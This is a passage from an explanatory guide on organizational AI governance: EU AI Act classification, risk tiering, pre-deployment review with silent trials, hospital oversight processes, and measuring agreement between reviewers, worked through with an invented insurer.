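Matching the lists poorly has a similar effect. An invoice may carry the name of a reseller while the log shows a web address, so a reviewer may count one product twice. If the reviewers overlooked five of the 60 matches, they would calculate 90 × 80 ÷ 55, or about 131 systems. Both teams also need the same rule for what counts as one system and should search the same period.

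A third search of a different kind can check the estimate of 120 systems. Suppose a staff survey finds 40 systems. If the estimate is right, the inventory should already contain about 37 of them. If it contains only 28, the real total may be closer to 157 (110 ÷ 0.7), and the oversight body should keep looking. No calculation can account for systems that none of the searches could have found, such as an agent that someone built inside the office software and doesn't think of as AI.

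### The AI Act's classification as a decision tree

Once a system is in the inventory, a reviewer needs to know its class under the AI Act. Schnitzer and colleagues turned the Act's rules into a sequence of questions, which two legal experts checked. In simplified form, they are:

1. Does the Act apply at all (Article 2)?
2. Is this an AI system (Article 3)?
3. Does it do something that Article 5 prohibits?
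4. Is it a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws in Annex I (Article 6(1))?
5. Is its purpose listed in Annex III and, if so, does an exemption in Article 6(3) apply?
6. Do the transparency duties in Article 50 apply?

The process ends if the answer to either of the first two questions is "no". If the answer to the third is "yes", the company may not use the system. A system is high-risk if the answer to the fourth is "yes", or if its purpose is listed in Annex III and no exemption applies. The reviewer still has to answer the sixth question for a high-risk system, because such a system can also have transparency duties.

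**Scope.** The Act covers organizations outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it, so it would apply to a Swiss company whose system scored claims for the invented insurer. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the exclusions include systems exclusively for military use, systems built solely for scientific research, and testing before release unless it takes place in real-world conditions. The Act also excludes free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or 50. An actuary's experimental model may be outside the Act until she tries it on real customers, but it still belongs in the inventory.

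**Definition.** A model that learns prices from past claims is normally an AI system, but a premium table that follows only fixed rules written by a person is not. Cases in between are less certain. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude certain systems because of their "limited capacity" to analyze patterns and adjust their output, but Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the guidelines don't define that phrase.

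Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans, among other things, harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, certain kinds of social scoring, and the untargeted collection of facial images to build recognition databases. Small differences between systems can change how the Act classifies them. A call-center tool that infers employees' emotions from their voices is prohibited unless it is used for medical or safety reasons. If it analyzes only customers' voices for emotion, it is generally high-risk. A chatbot that detects annoyance in what customers type is probably neither, because the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as a voice or a face.

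**Product safety.** The fourth question mainly concerns manufacturers. The 2026 amendment clarified that AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. None of the invented insurer's four systems is part of a product this question covers.

Annex III lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas and covers no others. Whether a system falls under a listed use depends on the purpose its provider intends. Having a person make the final decision doesn't change the class, so a CV-ranking tool is still high-risk even if its vendor tells recruiters to check the results.

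If a vendor presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would treat the assistant's purpose as including high-risk uses, especially feasible and foreseeable ones. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service doesn't change this if the vendor's advertising shows the assistant ranking applicants.

For insurers, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not motor or home insurance. Under the draft guidelines, it also covers private long-term care insurance and some personal pension products. PensionsEurope (2026), an industry association, wants the Commission to delete the reference to pensions because Annex III doesn't mention them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such disputes authoritatively.

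**Exemptions.** A system with a purpose in Annex III can still avoid the high-risk class if it meets one of the four conditions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*. The examples below follow the Commission's draft, partly adapted to an insurer:

| Condition | Example that could qualify | Example that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Writing a job description from requirements that a recruiter has set | Choosing the requirements itself |
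| Improving finished human work | Making a finished decision letter clearer | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case | Flagging completed decisions that differ from earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for open cases |
| Preparing for an assessment | Sorting applicants' degrees into standard categories | Scoring how well applicants fit the job |

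The Commission wants these conditions read narrowly. None of them exempts a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as health, reliability or performance at work. A tool that flags unusual hiring decisions would lose its exemption if it also evaluated the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made them.

The invented insurer's four systems come out as follows:

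| Question | CV-screening tool | Pricing model | Customer chatbot | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system within the Act's scope? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prohibited? | No | No | No | No |
| Covered by the product-safety route? | No | No | No | No |
| Purpose in Annex III? | Yes, recruitment | Yes, health-insurance pricing | No, while it only answers general questions | No |
| Exempt under Article 6(3)? | No, it ranks and profiles applicants | No, it profiles customers | Not relevant | Not relevant |
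| Transparency duties for the insurer? | None from ranking alone | None from pricing alone | Yes | No; any duty to mark output is the vendor's |
| Result | High-risk | High-risk | Transparency duties | Neither |

These answers describe the systems as they are today. If the chatbot started asking customers about their illnesses to estimate their premiums, it would move into the high-risk class.

### What happened when practitioners tried it

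Schnitzer and colleagues built their questions into a web tool and tested it in two phases at a company with more than 100,000 employees. They don't name the company, but all three researchers worked at Siemens. In the first phase, 11 practitioners each classified one of their own AI projects while at least two researchers watched. In the second, 67 people used the tool on their own. The software recorded their clicks, and they filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

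Twenty-one of the 67 said they had difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned the question about product-safety law and outside assessments. To answer it, they needed to know which of 20 EU laws applied to a product and when each required an outside assessment. Few engineers know this, and the question was harder when a system might end up in several products.

In the observed sessions, participants were also unsure what counted as an "AI system", a "safety component" or "direct interaction" with a person. Knowing EU machinery law could mislead them, because it defines "safety component" differently. When they reached the prohibited practices, several participants considered how someone might misuse their system rather than what it was for, and often misclassified it as a result.

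Participants looked at definitions and worked examples more than at any other kind of help, while links to the legal text were the least effective. Only six of the 67 clicked to get an expert's contact details, yet participants rated access to an expert highest in the questionnaire. The researchers think this is because most people don't need an expert, but those who do need one badly. An oversight body would probably do more good by providing a small collection of the company's own classified systems, with the reasons for each classification, than by writing a longer manual.

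The study did not measure how often people classified their systems correctly. The researchers saw misclassifications in the observed sessions but reported no rate, and in the second phase they did not compare the answers with an expert's. Of those who answered the question after the first phase, half said they felt confident using the tool by themselves. Confidence and reported difficulty are poor substitutes for accuracy, because someone who misunderstands "safety component" without noticing will report no difficulty. The study also didn't compare different people's answers about the same system, so it provides little support for its conclusion that such help makes classification more consistent.

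An insurer rarely has to think about machinery law, but it often has to decide whether a tool only prepares an assessment or also influences it. In both kinds of company, the system's owner can supply the facts, but a reviewer who regularly classifies systems should choose the legal class.

Software can help check how systems have been classified. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, had a small language model look up relevant articles of the Act and classify 339 invented systems. It recognized 88 percent of the high-risk systems and 89 percent of the prohibited ones, but only 29 percent of those with minimal risk. Its errors mostly put systems in classes that were too strict. Newer models may well do better. The test descriptions were tidier than real inventory entries, because another language model wrote each one to fit a given class, and legal experts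 still need to validate them. A reviewer could reasonably use such a tool to find entries where its classification differs from the human one, and then look at those again.

### Why the legal class makes a poor risk tier

The inventory has to record each system's legal class, because that determines what the law requires. A separate risk tier determines how closely the oversight body examines the system. Using the legal class for both purposes would direct the body's attention to the wrong systems, even though it would save work.

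The invented insurer's claims-checking tool and coding assistant both fall outside the high-risk class, despite the harm they could do. The Act's classes concern harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the Act may impose no duties for a system that could expose trade secrets or lose the company a lot of money. The class also doesn't depend on scale, so a CV-screening tool that ranks 20 applicants a year is in the same class as one that ranks 6,000.

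Article 7 of the Act contains a better starting point for tiers. It lists eleven factors that the European Commission must consider before it adds a use to Annex III, and an organization can apply the same factors to its own systems. The factors include how widely people use a system, how independently it acts, whether a person can override it, how severe the harm could be, whether the people affected can opt out, how much power they have, and how easily someone can reverse the outcome.

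The list also includes the system's benefits. The oversight body should consider these when deciding whether to approve it, but they are a poor reason to examine it less closely, because even a very useful claims tool can make serious mistakes.

Combining the answers is harder than collecting them. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm but doesn't explain how to combine them. Many organizations multiply a score for each. Suppose the claims tool has a 1 percent chance of causing a harm that scores 100, and the chatbot has a 50 percent chance of causing one that scores 2. Both products are 1, so the systems look equally risky, even though the claims tool could delay a cancer patient's treatment and the chatbot might give customers the wrong opening hours. Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*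 that the Act implies putting severity first. This also suits organizations with new systems, because they usually know more about what could go wrong than about how often it will.

The invented insurer therefore doesn't add or multiply scores. A single serious feature is enough to put a system in a higher tier:

| Tier | A system belongs here if | Examples | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | It is high-risk under the Act, it helps decide whether someone gets insurance, a payment or a job, or it can change customers' money or records without a person's approval | CV-screening tool, pricing model, claims-checking tool | 20 |
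| Middle | It is not in the high tier, but it communicates with customers, uses personal data, or produces something that goes into a high-tier system | Customer chatbot, coding assistant | 30 |
| Low | None of the above applies | Search tool for the staff handbook | 60 |

A system that the Act exempts only because of its age stays in the high tier, since an applicant suffers the same harm from an old tool as from a new one. If several systems together shape one decision, they all take the tier of that decision.

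Rules like these are easier to apply consistently than a score with ten components, but they are crude. They put a tool that helps choose summer interns in the same tier as the pricing model. They can also put more systems in the high tier than anyone has time to review. If that happens, the oversight body should change the rule for every system and record why, rather than move individual systems down until the workload is manageable.

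### When owners prefer a lower tier

A lower tier means less work for the owner, so owners have a reason to play down what their systems do. Gil Gasiola and colleagues call the legal version of this "risk hacking". Providers and deployers who can choose how to measure their own risks may choose a method that puts their systems in a lower class. Owners may also play down a system without being dishonest. For example, a head of recruitment may sincerely believe that her tool only supports her recruiters.

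EU law lets national authorities check a provider's classification, order it to comply with the high-risk rules and fine it if it misclassified a system to avoid them. An organization's internal rule needs similar safeguards, as shown by the US agencies that removed high-impact labels around a compliance deadline.

The most effective measure is probably to take the choice of tier away from the owner. At the invented insurer, the owner answers factual questions and a reviewer assigns the tier. One question is "How many applicants below 30th place got an interview last year?", and the reviewer can check the answer in the logs. If none did, the tool is in effect rejecting people. If the question were "Is the tool a major influence on hiring?", the owner could more easily give a convenient answer.

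Moving a system down a tier requires a written reason and a second reviewer, while moving it up requires neither. The oversight body reports every downward move and its date to the chief risk officer, alongside the compliance figures, so a department that lowers five systems in the month before a review will have to explain why.

Reviewers should also check some of the low-tier entries at random. If six of the 60 are in the wrong tier, a random sample of 12 has about a 75 percent chance of including at least one. A reviewer who finds one should look for others from the same department or based on the same misunderstanding, because these errors often share a cause.

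Newly discovered systems need a provisional tier. The invented insurer places them in the high tier until the owner completes the entry, which gives the owner a reason to finish it quickly. But the oversight body shouldn't automatically switch off a tool because someone reported it late. If a claims handler admits to using a free chatbot and immediately loses access to it, her colleagues are unlikely to report theirs.

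## Reviewing a system before it is used

A review of a high-tier system can take months. Hospitals have published more detail about such reviews than most other organizations, but according to *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), they have no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when staff use clinical AI.

Suppose the invented insurer's claims department wants to replace its claims-checking tool with a newer one from an outside vendor. The new tool flags health-insurance claims that may be invalid, and a claims handler examines each flagged claim before the company decides whether to pay it. The tool affects whether someone gets paid, so it belongs in the high tier and needs a full review.

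### The submission and the impact assessment

Joyce and colleagues recommend that two separate teams take part in a review. The deployment team, which wants to use the tool, includes somebody who knows the work and somebody who understands the technology, even if a vendor built it. It writes a submission covering the tool's purpose, its known risks, test results, a monitoring plan and the names of the people responsible. A governance team, ideally sharing no members with the deployment team, checks the submission, asks for whatever is missing and makes a recommendation to the oversight body.

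The submission should start by explaining what problem the tool is meant to solve. At UCI Health in California, that question guides nearly every discussion of AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?* If the invented insurer's head of claims writes that the old tool misses duplicate invoices, the reviewer can test whether the new one finds more of them, whereas "better customer service" is too vague to test in this way.

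The impact assessment comes next. If the tool wrongly flags a valid claim, a sick customer waits longer for the money. A handler may also trust the flag too much and refuse the claim. The tool may wrongly flag some groups of customers more often than others. For each harm, the deployment team estimates how severe and likely it is and proposes a remedy. The AI Act doesn't require a fundamental rights impact assessment for this tool, so the insurer in this example can use its own shorter format.

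The reviewer should check some of the claims department's statements against records. If the department promises that handlers will examine every flagged claim within two working days, but they currently take nine, the reviewer should give the promise little weight.

### Tests on the organization's own data

A model can do well on its developer's data for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) describes a public set of medical images in which 80 percent of patients with a collapsed lung had already been treated with a chest tube. A model trained on those images may learn to recognize the tube. It could then miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

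Hussein and colleagues report that most US hospitals use predictive models, but only two-thirds test them locally for accuracy and only half for bias.

At the invented insurer, the reviewer takes 5,000 claims that handlers settled last year, of which 200 were invalid. Before anyone runs the tool, she writes down what counts as a pass. The tool must flag at least 80 percent of the invalid claims and no more than 4 percent of the valid ones. She also sets a 6 percent limit on wrongly flagged claims in each of several groups, such as older customers and claims with foreign invoices.

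The tool flags 170 of the 200 invalid claims and 144 of the 4,800 valid ones, so it passes both general tests. It also stays within the limit for every group she can check, but the archive contains no claims with foreign invoices.

The vendor's brochure describes the tool as "96 percent accurate". This may well be true, but a tool that never flagged anything would also be right about 4,800 of these 5,000 claims, or 96 percent. The reviewer needs to know how often the tool makes each kind of error, because missing an invalid claim costs the company money and flagging a valid one hurts a customer.

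### The silent trial

In a silent trial, an organization runs a system on current cases and records the output, but nobody acts on it. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London did this with a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes the trial, which covered 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. The model made each prediction on admission, and the researchers later compared it with the actual length of stay. Clinicians couldn't see the predictions, so the predictions couldn't influence when a child went home.

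Silent trials can also change how an organization sets up a system. An NHS project ran one on software that prioritizes chest X-rays with possible signs of lung cancer. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the team used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

The invented insurer runs its new tool silently for eight weeks, while handlers go on working with the old one. These are the results of both tests:

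| Measure | Threshold | 5,000 past claims | 6,000 claims in the silent trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid claims that the tool flagged | At least 80% | 170 of 200 (85%) | 199 of 240 (83%) |
| Valid claims that it wrongly flagged | At most 4% | 144 of 4,800 (3%) | 221 of 5,760 (3.8%) |
| Valid claims with foreign invoices that it wrongly flagged | At most 6% | None in the archive | 60 of 400 (15%) |

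The tool passes overall but fails badly on foreign invoices, a problem the archive couldn't have revealed. It also produced 420 flags in the eight-week trial, about 53 a week, and the department needs enough handlers to examine them.

These figures are accurate only if the handlers decided every claim correctly, and handlers make mistakes. Some of the 221 flags counted as wrong may be correct, because a handler may have paid an invalid claim. A second handler should therefore re-examine a sample of the disagreements without knowing the tool's output or the first handler's decision.

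A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the output. Once they act on it, the organization has to find out whether the whole workflow improves results, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* explains. If handlers nearly always agree with the flags, the tool may be good or the handlers may have stopped checking. There is also no standard way to run a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in clinical use, found that methods vary and cites another review that found no formal guidance for healthcare.

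### The verdict

The invented insurer's oversight body can approve the tool, approve it with conditions or refuse it. It approves the tool for domestic invoices only, because the tool works well on those but not on foreign ones. The tool wrongly flagged 161 of 5,360 valid domestic claims, or 3 percent. Handlers continue to check foreign invoices themselves, and the vendor can submit an improved version.

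A condition should be easy to check. Here, the IT department can configure the software so that foreign invoices never reach the tool, which is more reliable than telling 40 handlers to ignore some of its flags.

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) lists reasons for a hospital not to deploy a tool, including unreliable input data, performance that doesn't carry over to the local setting, unresolved risks to particular groups of patients, and the lack of a justifiable response to the output. The last is easy to overlook, but an accurate warning doesn't help if nobody has time to act on it or no useful treatment exists.

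The oversight body also has to record its reasons, the version it reviewed and the permitted uses. Few hospitals seem to have such records readily available. In a survey reported by Advisory Board (2025), only 22 percent of respondents said they could produce a complete audit trail for their AI within 30 days.

### Duke Health's phases and checkpoints

Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, has one of the best-known review processes, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Oversight, or ABCDS. Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, describe its four phases:

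| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Model development | Developers test the model on data from past patients |
| Silent evaluation | The model runs on current patients' data, but clinical teams get no alerts |
| Effectiveness evaluation | A small group of users tries the model, and the team compares its performance and uptake with an existing standard |
| General deployment | Clinicians use the model more widely in their normal work, and the team monitors it regularly |

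Duke can stop a model at checkpoints in the process. One committee and three specialized subcommittees review the models. They were responsible for 52 models when Duke researchers published a description of the process in 2022, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*.

The phases limit the damage a bad model can do. A model that fails on old records is never used on patients, and one that confuses its users does so only in a small group. Testing in phases takes time, because each phase has to produce enough cases to judge the model.

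Duke now has a single entry point for all technology decisions and adds oversight when a product involves AI, according to *Duke Health Tightens AI Governance, Scales Pilots* (2025). This is sensible because staff don't have to work out whether a product contains AI to know where to send a request.

### UW Health's committee

UW Health, a hospital group in Wisconsin, started with a separate working group for each AI tool. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) explains that these groups worked quickly and had the right expertise, but after several tools the organization needed an overview and more consistent rules. It therefore created a central committee that every clinical AI proposal has to go through.

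The central committee doesn't do all the detailed work. Someone who wants a tool answers the basic questions on a form, and the committee considers the proposed use. It can then appoint a subcommittee with the relevant expertise, which completes the form and evaluates the tool. All the subcommittees apply the same five principles, roughly as follows:

- UW Health tests every model on its own data, including vendors' models, and clinicians check the results.
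- The evaluation covers practical matters such as the number of alarms, fairness and cost, as well as statistical accuracy.
- The output reaches the right person at the right time and, where possible, leads to a specific action.
- Monitoring includes criteria for evaluating the model again.
- The principles of medical ethics apply at every stage.

The committee covers AI that affects clinical care, including models that predict how long patients will stay and how many beds the hospital will need. It does not cover models without a clear connection to care, such as one that predicts whether a patient will pay. It also doesn't necessarily oversee AI in an approved medical device if UW Health can't modify the AI and its performance is already well known. Liao and colleagues give the example of software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease.

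These exclusions save work, but the second is risky because a device that performed well elsewhere can do badly with a different camera or different patients. The first exclusion would suit an insurer even less than a hospital, since many of an insurer's most important decisions are about money.

### How often reviewers say no

Published figures on refusals are scarce. By 2022, UW Health's process had overseen ten deployments, the retirement of two tools that were no longer needed, and one case in which a tool performed too poorly to deploy. According to UC Davis Health's *Analytics Oversight Committee (AOC)*, the California health system's committee started work in March 2021, evaluated 20 models and approved 14, some only on condition that a pilot succeeded. The committee didn't necessarily refuse the other six, since owners may have withdrawn some and others may have been awaiting a decision.

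A low refusal rate could mean that the committee is too lenient, or that departments fix or drop weak proposals before the vote. To tell these apart, an oversight body should also count the requests that owners withdrew or changed during the review. The invented insurer's new claims tool would count as an approval, even though the review changed how the company will use it.

### One standard for different systems

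Reviewers can't use the same test for a CV-screening tool and a coding assistant, but they can ask the same core questions about both and add a module of further questions specific to each type of system.

Duke Health's draft form for faster reviews, the *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), has the same headings for every tool: clinical value and safety, fairness, usability, regulatory compliance and transparency. Under these headings, the team reports a small test on representative patients, a monitoring plan and the criteria for retiring the tool. Tools that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared need some additional evidence, such as calibration data, and the training plan for an imaging tool must cover quality assurance.

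Bryan Health, in Nebraska, divides the questions by expertise. Joyce and colleagues report that a central group first decides whether a proposal needs a full review. If it does, five groups each complete a 12-question assessment of their own area: clinical matters, IT and security, law and compliance, quality, or data analytics. The central group then combines their findings into one risk profile. The first step is essential because 60 questions would be too many for a tool such as a meeting summarizer.

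The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, has published a shared checklist, the *Responsible AI Checklist* (2025), which separates the role of reporting evidence from the role of reviewing it.

For the invented insurer, the core could consist of six questions:

1. What problem does the system solve, and how do people handle it now?
2. Whom could it harm, and how badly?
3. How often does it make a harmful error on the company's own data?
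4. Do errors affect some groups more than others?
5. Who watches the system, and what can that person do?
6. How will the company notice a failure and work without the system?

The modules turn the third question into a test. The examples and thresholds here are invented:

| System | Harmful error | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | It ranks a good applicant too low for anyone to read the CV | Recruiters read 200 low-ranked CVs without knowing the rank | At most 4 should have led to an interview |
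| Pricing model | It overestimates the medical costs of a group of customers | Actuaries compare last year's predictions with actual costs for each group | At most 5% too high in any group |
| Customer chatbot | It gives a wrong answer about what a policy covers | Staff check its answers to 300 real questions | At most 3 wrong, and none about emergencies |
| Coding assistant | It introduces a security flaw that gets into finished code | Engineers inspect 100 finished changes made with the assistant and 100 made without | No more flaws than without it |

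These thresholds can't be identical, but each should follow from the same reasoning. Current practice is a useful starting point. A tool that overlooks 4 good applicants in 200 is an improvement if human recruiters overlook 5, but 4 is too many if they overlook only 1. Joyce and colleagues likewise recommend comparing a tool with current human decisions where possible. If current practice is poor, the oversight body can set a stricter threshold.

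Reviewers should fix the threshold before the test, because people who have already bought a system tend to accept almost any result. They should also consider how much they can conclude from a sample. If the chatbot answers all 300 questions correctly, its true error rate could still be about 1 percent.

An organization can go further and let the thresholds determine the verdict. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for governing medical AI that changes over time, has four possible verdicts: approval, conditional approval, clinical review and rejection. It combines minimum safety values with a fixed reference for good performance. In a test on sepsis prediction, one version went to clinical review because its performance had fallen below the reference.

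Threshold rules give the same result for the same numbers, whereas a committee may not. But they miss anything nobody measured, such as a confusing screen. The hypothetical insurer therefore treats a failed threshold as a reason to refuse or restrict a system, and the oversight body still decides on systems that pass.

### Purchased systems whose makers disclose little

A vendor may refuse to reveal how its system works, what data it learned from or how it performs for different groups. In the survey reported by Advisory Board, 80 percent of respondents said vendors' claims about AI were hard to verify without formal governance.

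The buyer is still responsible. Ngwu argues that a hospital may rely on a vendor for technical documents and updates, but it has to authorize the tool itself and keep its own record of the version in use. The reviewer at the invented insurer can ask the vendor for:

- the uses the vendor designed and tested the system for, and those it advises against;
- test results for each relevant group, with the number of cases;
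- known failures;
- notice before any change that could affect the results;
- access to logs, and a statement of what the vendor does with the company's data.

If the vendor doesn't answer, the reviewer should not assume the answer would have been reassuring. She can still test the system from outside by running the company's own cases through it and checking the output, as the invented insurer did with the claims tool. *Health systems shift AI governance as use grows*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, developed its own testing tools because many AI companies couldn't properly validate or monitor their products on its data.

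Testing a system from outside can reveal common errors but will probably miss rare ones, and the results may no longer hold after an update. This may be good enough for a low-tier system, but for a high-tier one the oversight body can restrict the use, insist on a contract that requires notice of updates, or refuse the system. The body has the most influence before the company signs, so it should review the system before the purchase. UCI Health, for example, puts every AI proposal through a procurement review first.

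A vendor's claim that it has removed bias also needs to be tested locally. Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of methods for reducing bias in healthcare algorithms, all published by November 2022. Most reported success, but none had tested the methods in real clinical settings.

Nobody can test every possible use of a general-purpose assistant. Joyce and colleagues recommend that the deployment team define a range of uses and test the tool for those. The invented insurer could approve an assistant for drafting letters and summarizing meetings, and require a new request before anyone uses it to assess claims.

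UW Health acknowledges that its committee may miss AI inside a larger product that the vendor doesn't market as an algorithm.

### How much time the reviews take

The invented insurer's reviewers spend about 40 hours on a high-tier system, including time to analyze a silent trial. They spend eight hours on a middle-tier system, enough for the core questions, one module and a small test. A reviewer spends half an hour on a low-tier system, checking the inventory entry and the owner's short answers.

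| Tier | Systems | Hours per review | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Middle | 30 | 8 | 240 |
| Low | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| All | 110 | | 1,070 |

Giving every system the full review would take 110 × 40 = 4,400 hours. If a full-time reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for reviews, the tiers reduce the work from almost three full-time reviewers to about 0.7. These figures don't include the time that owners and IT staff spend on a review.

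The high tier accounts for three-quarters of the review hours, so the total depends mostly on how many systems are in it. Moving ten systems from the middle tier to the high tier would add 320 hours, while doubling the time for every low-tier review would add only 30.

Hospitals also vary the depth of their reviews. At Geisinger, in Pennsylvania, a little more than half of the requests are low-risk and get a light review, according to This Week Health. HIMSS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Review at an Academic Healthcare System* (2026) describes a health system with two review tracks, a checklist that lets teams certify basic compliance themselves and a more detailed risk analysis.

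### Whether review slows useful work

Review slows useful work. People interviewed by Hadley and colleagues described approvals that took more than a year. In a November 2025 press release about US health systems, Elion reported nearly three requests for every two committee decisions. More than three-quarters of the health systems had two or fewer full-time staff running the program, although two-thirds involved at least 15 people in the work.

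If an organization receives 60 requests a year and decides 40, its backlog will reach 40 requests after two years, which is a full year's work.

Waiting can also use up more staff hours than the review. Suppose the invented insurer's new claims tool saves handlers 50 hours of work a week. The eight-week silent trial then delays 400 hours of savings, ten times what the reviewer spends on the case. But without the trial, the tool would have checked foreign invoices too. At the rate observed, it would have wrongly flagged about 390 valid claims a year, delaying money the company owed those customers. The trial seems worth the delay for this tool, but it would be a waste of time for a tool that searches the staff handbook.

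A review can also reveal costs that the department has overlooked. DHInsights describes a health system where AI tools for sorting urgent X-rays and scans worked but required permanent spending on training, governance and compliance that was not in the business case that got the tools approved.

The best way to save time is probably to match the depth of review to how mature a project is and how much it could affect people, as Eto, Miller, Lifson and colleagues (2026) propose for research on healthcare AI. For example, an actuary testing a model on old, anonymized claims needs little more than a data protection check, and the full review can wait until she wants to use the model on customers.

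The invented insurer can also shorten the wait without dropping any tests. Once the company has settled how the vendor will protect customers' data, the silent trial can start while a lawyer reads the contract. The reviewer can base the trial's length on the number of cases she needs, which a busy department may supply in three weeks. Publishing how long each step takes also helps. If a request has spent five of its nine weeks waiting for the vendor's answers, hiring another reviewer won't speed it up much.

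## Getting different reviewers to reach the same verdict

Even with a test threshold fixed in advance, reviewers still have to judge which tier a system belongs in, how badly an error could hurt somebody and whether the evidence is good enough. If one reviewer at the invented insurer gives the CV-screening tool a full review and a colleague would have approved it in half an hour, the tool's treatment depends on who reviews it.

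### Kappa and the invented insurer's first pass

Before the invented insurer settled its tiers, two reviewers separately decided which of the 110 known systems belonged in the high tier:

| | Reviewer B: high | Reviewer B: not high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: high | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| Reviewer A: not high | 8 | 75 | 83 |
| Total | 23 | 87 | 110 |

They agreed on 90 systems, or 82 percent. But both thought that most systems were not high-tier, so they would often have agreed even if they had picked at random. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

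kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Reviewer A put 24.5 percent of the systems in the high tier and reviewer B put 20.9 percent there. At those rates, random choices would match on "high" for 0.245 × 0.209 = 5.1 percent of systems and on "not high" for 0.755 × 0.791 = 59.7 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 64.8 percent, and

kappa = (0.818 − 0.648) ÷ (1 − 0.648) ≈ 0.48

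A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These two reviewers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A rough 95 percent range for their kappa is 0.28 to 0.69, so even reviewing 110 systems doesn't give a very precise estimate.

The table also shows that each reviewer put systems in the high tier that the other left out. They therefore disagree about particular systems, because if reviewer A were simply stricter, her high-tier list would include everything on reviewer B's. The oversight body discussed the 20 disputed systems and put five of them in the high tier, which brought that tier to 20 systems.

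### High agreement with a low kappa

Kappa can be close to zero even when reviewers nearly always agree. Suppose two reviewers each approve 105 of the 110 systems and refuse five, but no system is refused by both. They agree on 100 systems, or 91 percent, yet kappa is about −0.05. The low kappa is a justified warning, because the reviewers never agree on which systems to refuse.

*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem. Five AI ethics experts rated 37 requirements that a software tool had derived from the AI Act for two open-source systems. On each criterion, pairs of experts agreed 91 to 93 percent of the time on whether a requirement met the pass mark. But Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, was slightly below zero for correctness and completeness. Almost every score was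 4 or 5 out of 5, so the ratings give little evidence of whether the experts would have recognized the same bad requirement.

An oversight body should therefore report the percentage, the kappa and the table of counts together. Any one of them can mislead.

### Scales with more than two levels

On an ordered scale, a disagreement between "low" and "middle" is less serious than one between "low" and "high". Ordinary kappa counts both as complete disagreements, while weighted kappa counts the smaller one as partial agreement. A gap of two levels counts twice as much as a gap of one with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights.

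In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) had two assessors use a scale from 0 to 3 to score 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects. The assessors could use only specified files as evidence. They gave the same score in 18 of the 30 cases (60 percent), differed by one level in 11, and differed by two levels in one, where the scores were 0 and 2.

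So their scores were 0.43 levels apart on average. Random scores with the same frequencies would have been 1.04 levels apart, so linear weighted kappa is 1 − 0.43 ÷ 1.04, or about 0.58. Unweighted kappa is 0.41 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.73. An organization should choose its weights before it sees the scores, because the choice can make agreement on the same 30 pairs look mediocre or good.

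The assessors were also within one level of each other in 97 percent of cases, though chance alone would have produced that much agreement in about 68 percent.

Many of the splits arose because documentation described a practice, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, but the files didn't show that anybody enforced it. The two assessors looked at the evidence again and, if it was still ambiguous, kept the lower score. Huang and colleagues' framework then uses fixed rules to turn the scores into risk levels. The same scores always produce the same risk levels, but the rules can't correct an inconsistent score.

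### How well people agree about the AI Act

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues broke Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into 87 requirements. Four raters sorted these into those that address a risk specific to AI, those that require a process and those that require documents. Their agreement was 0.69 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

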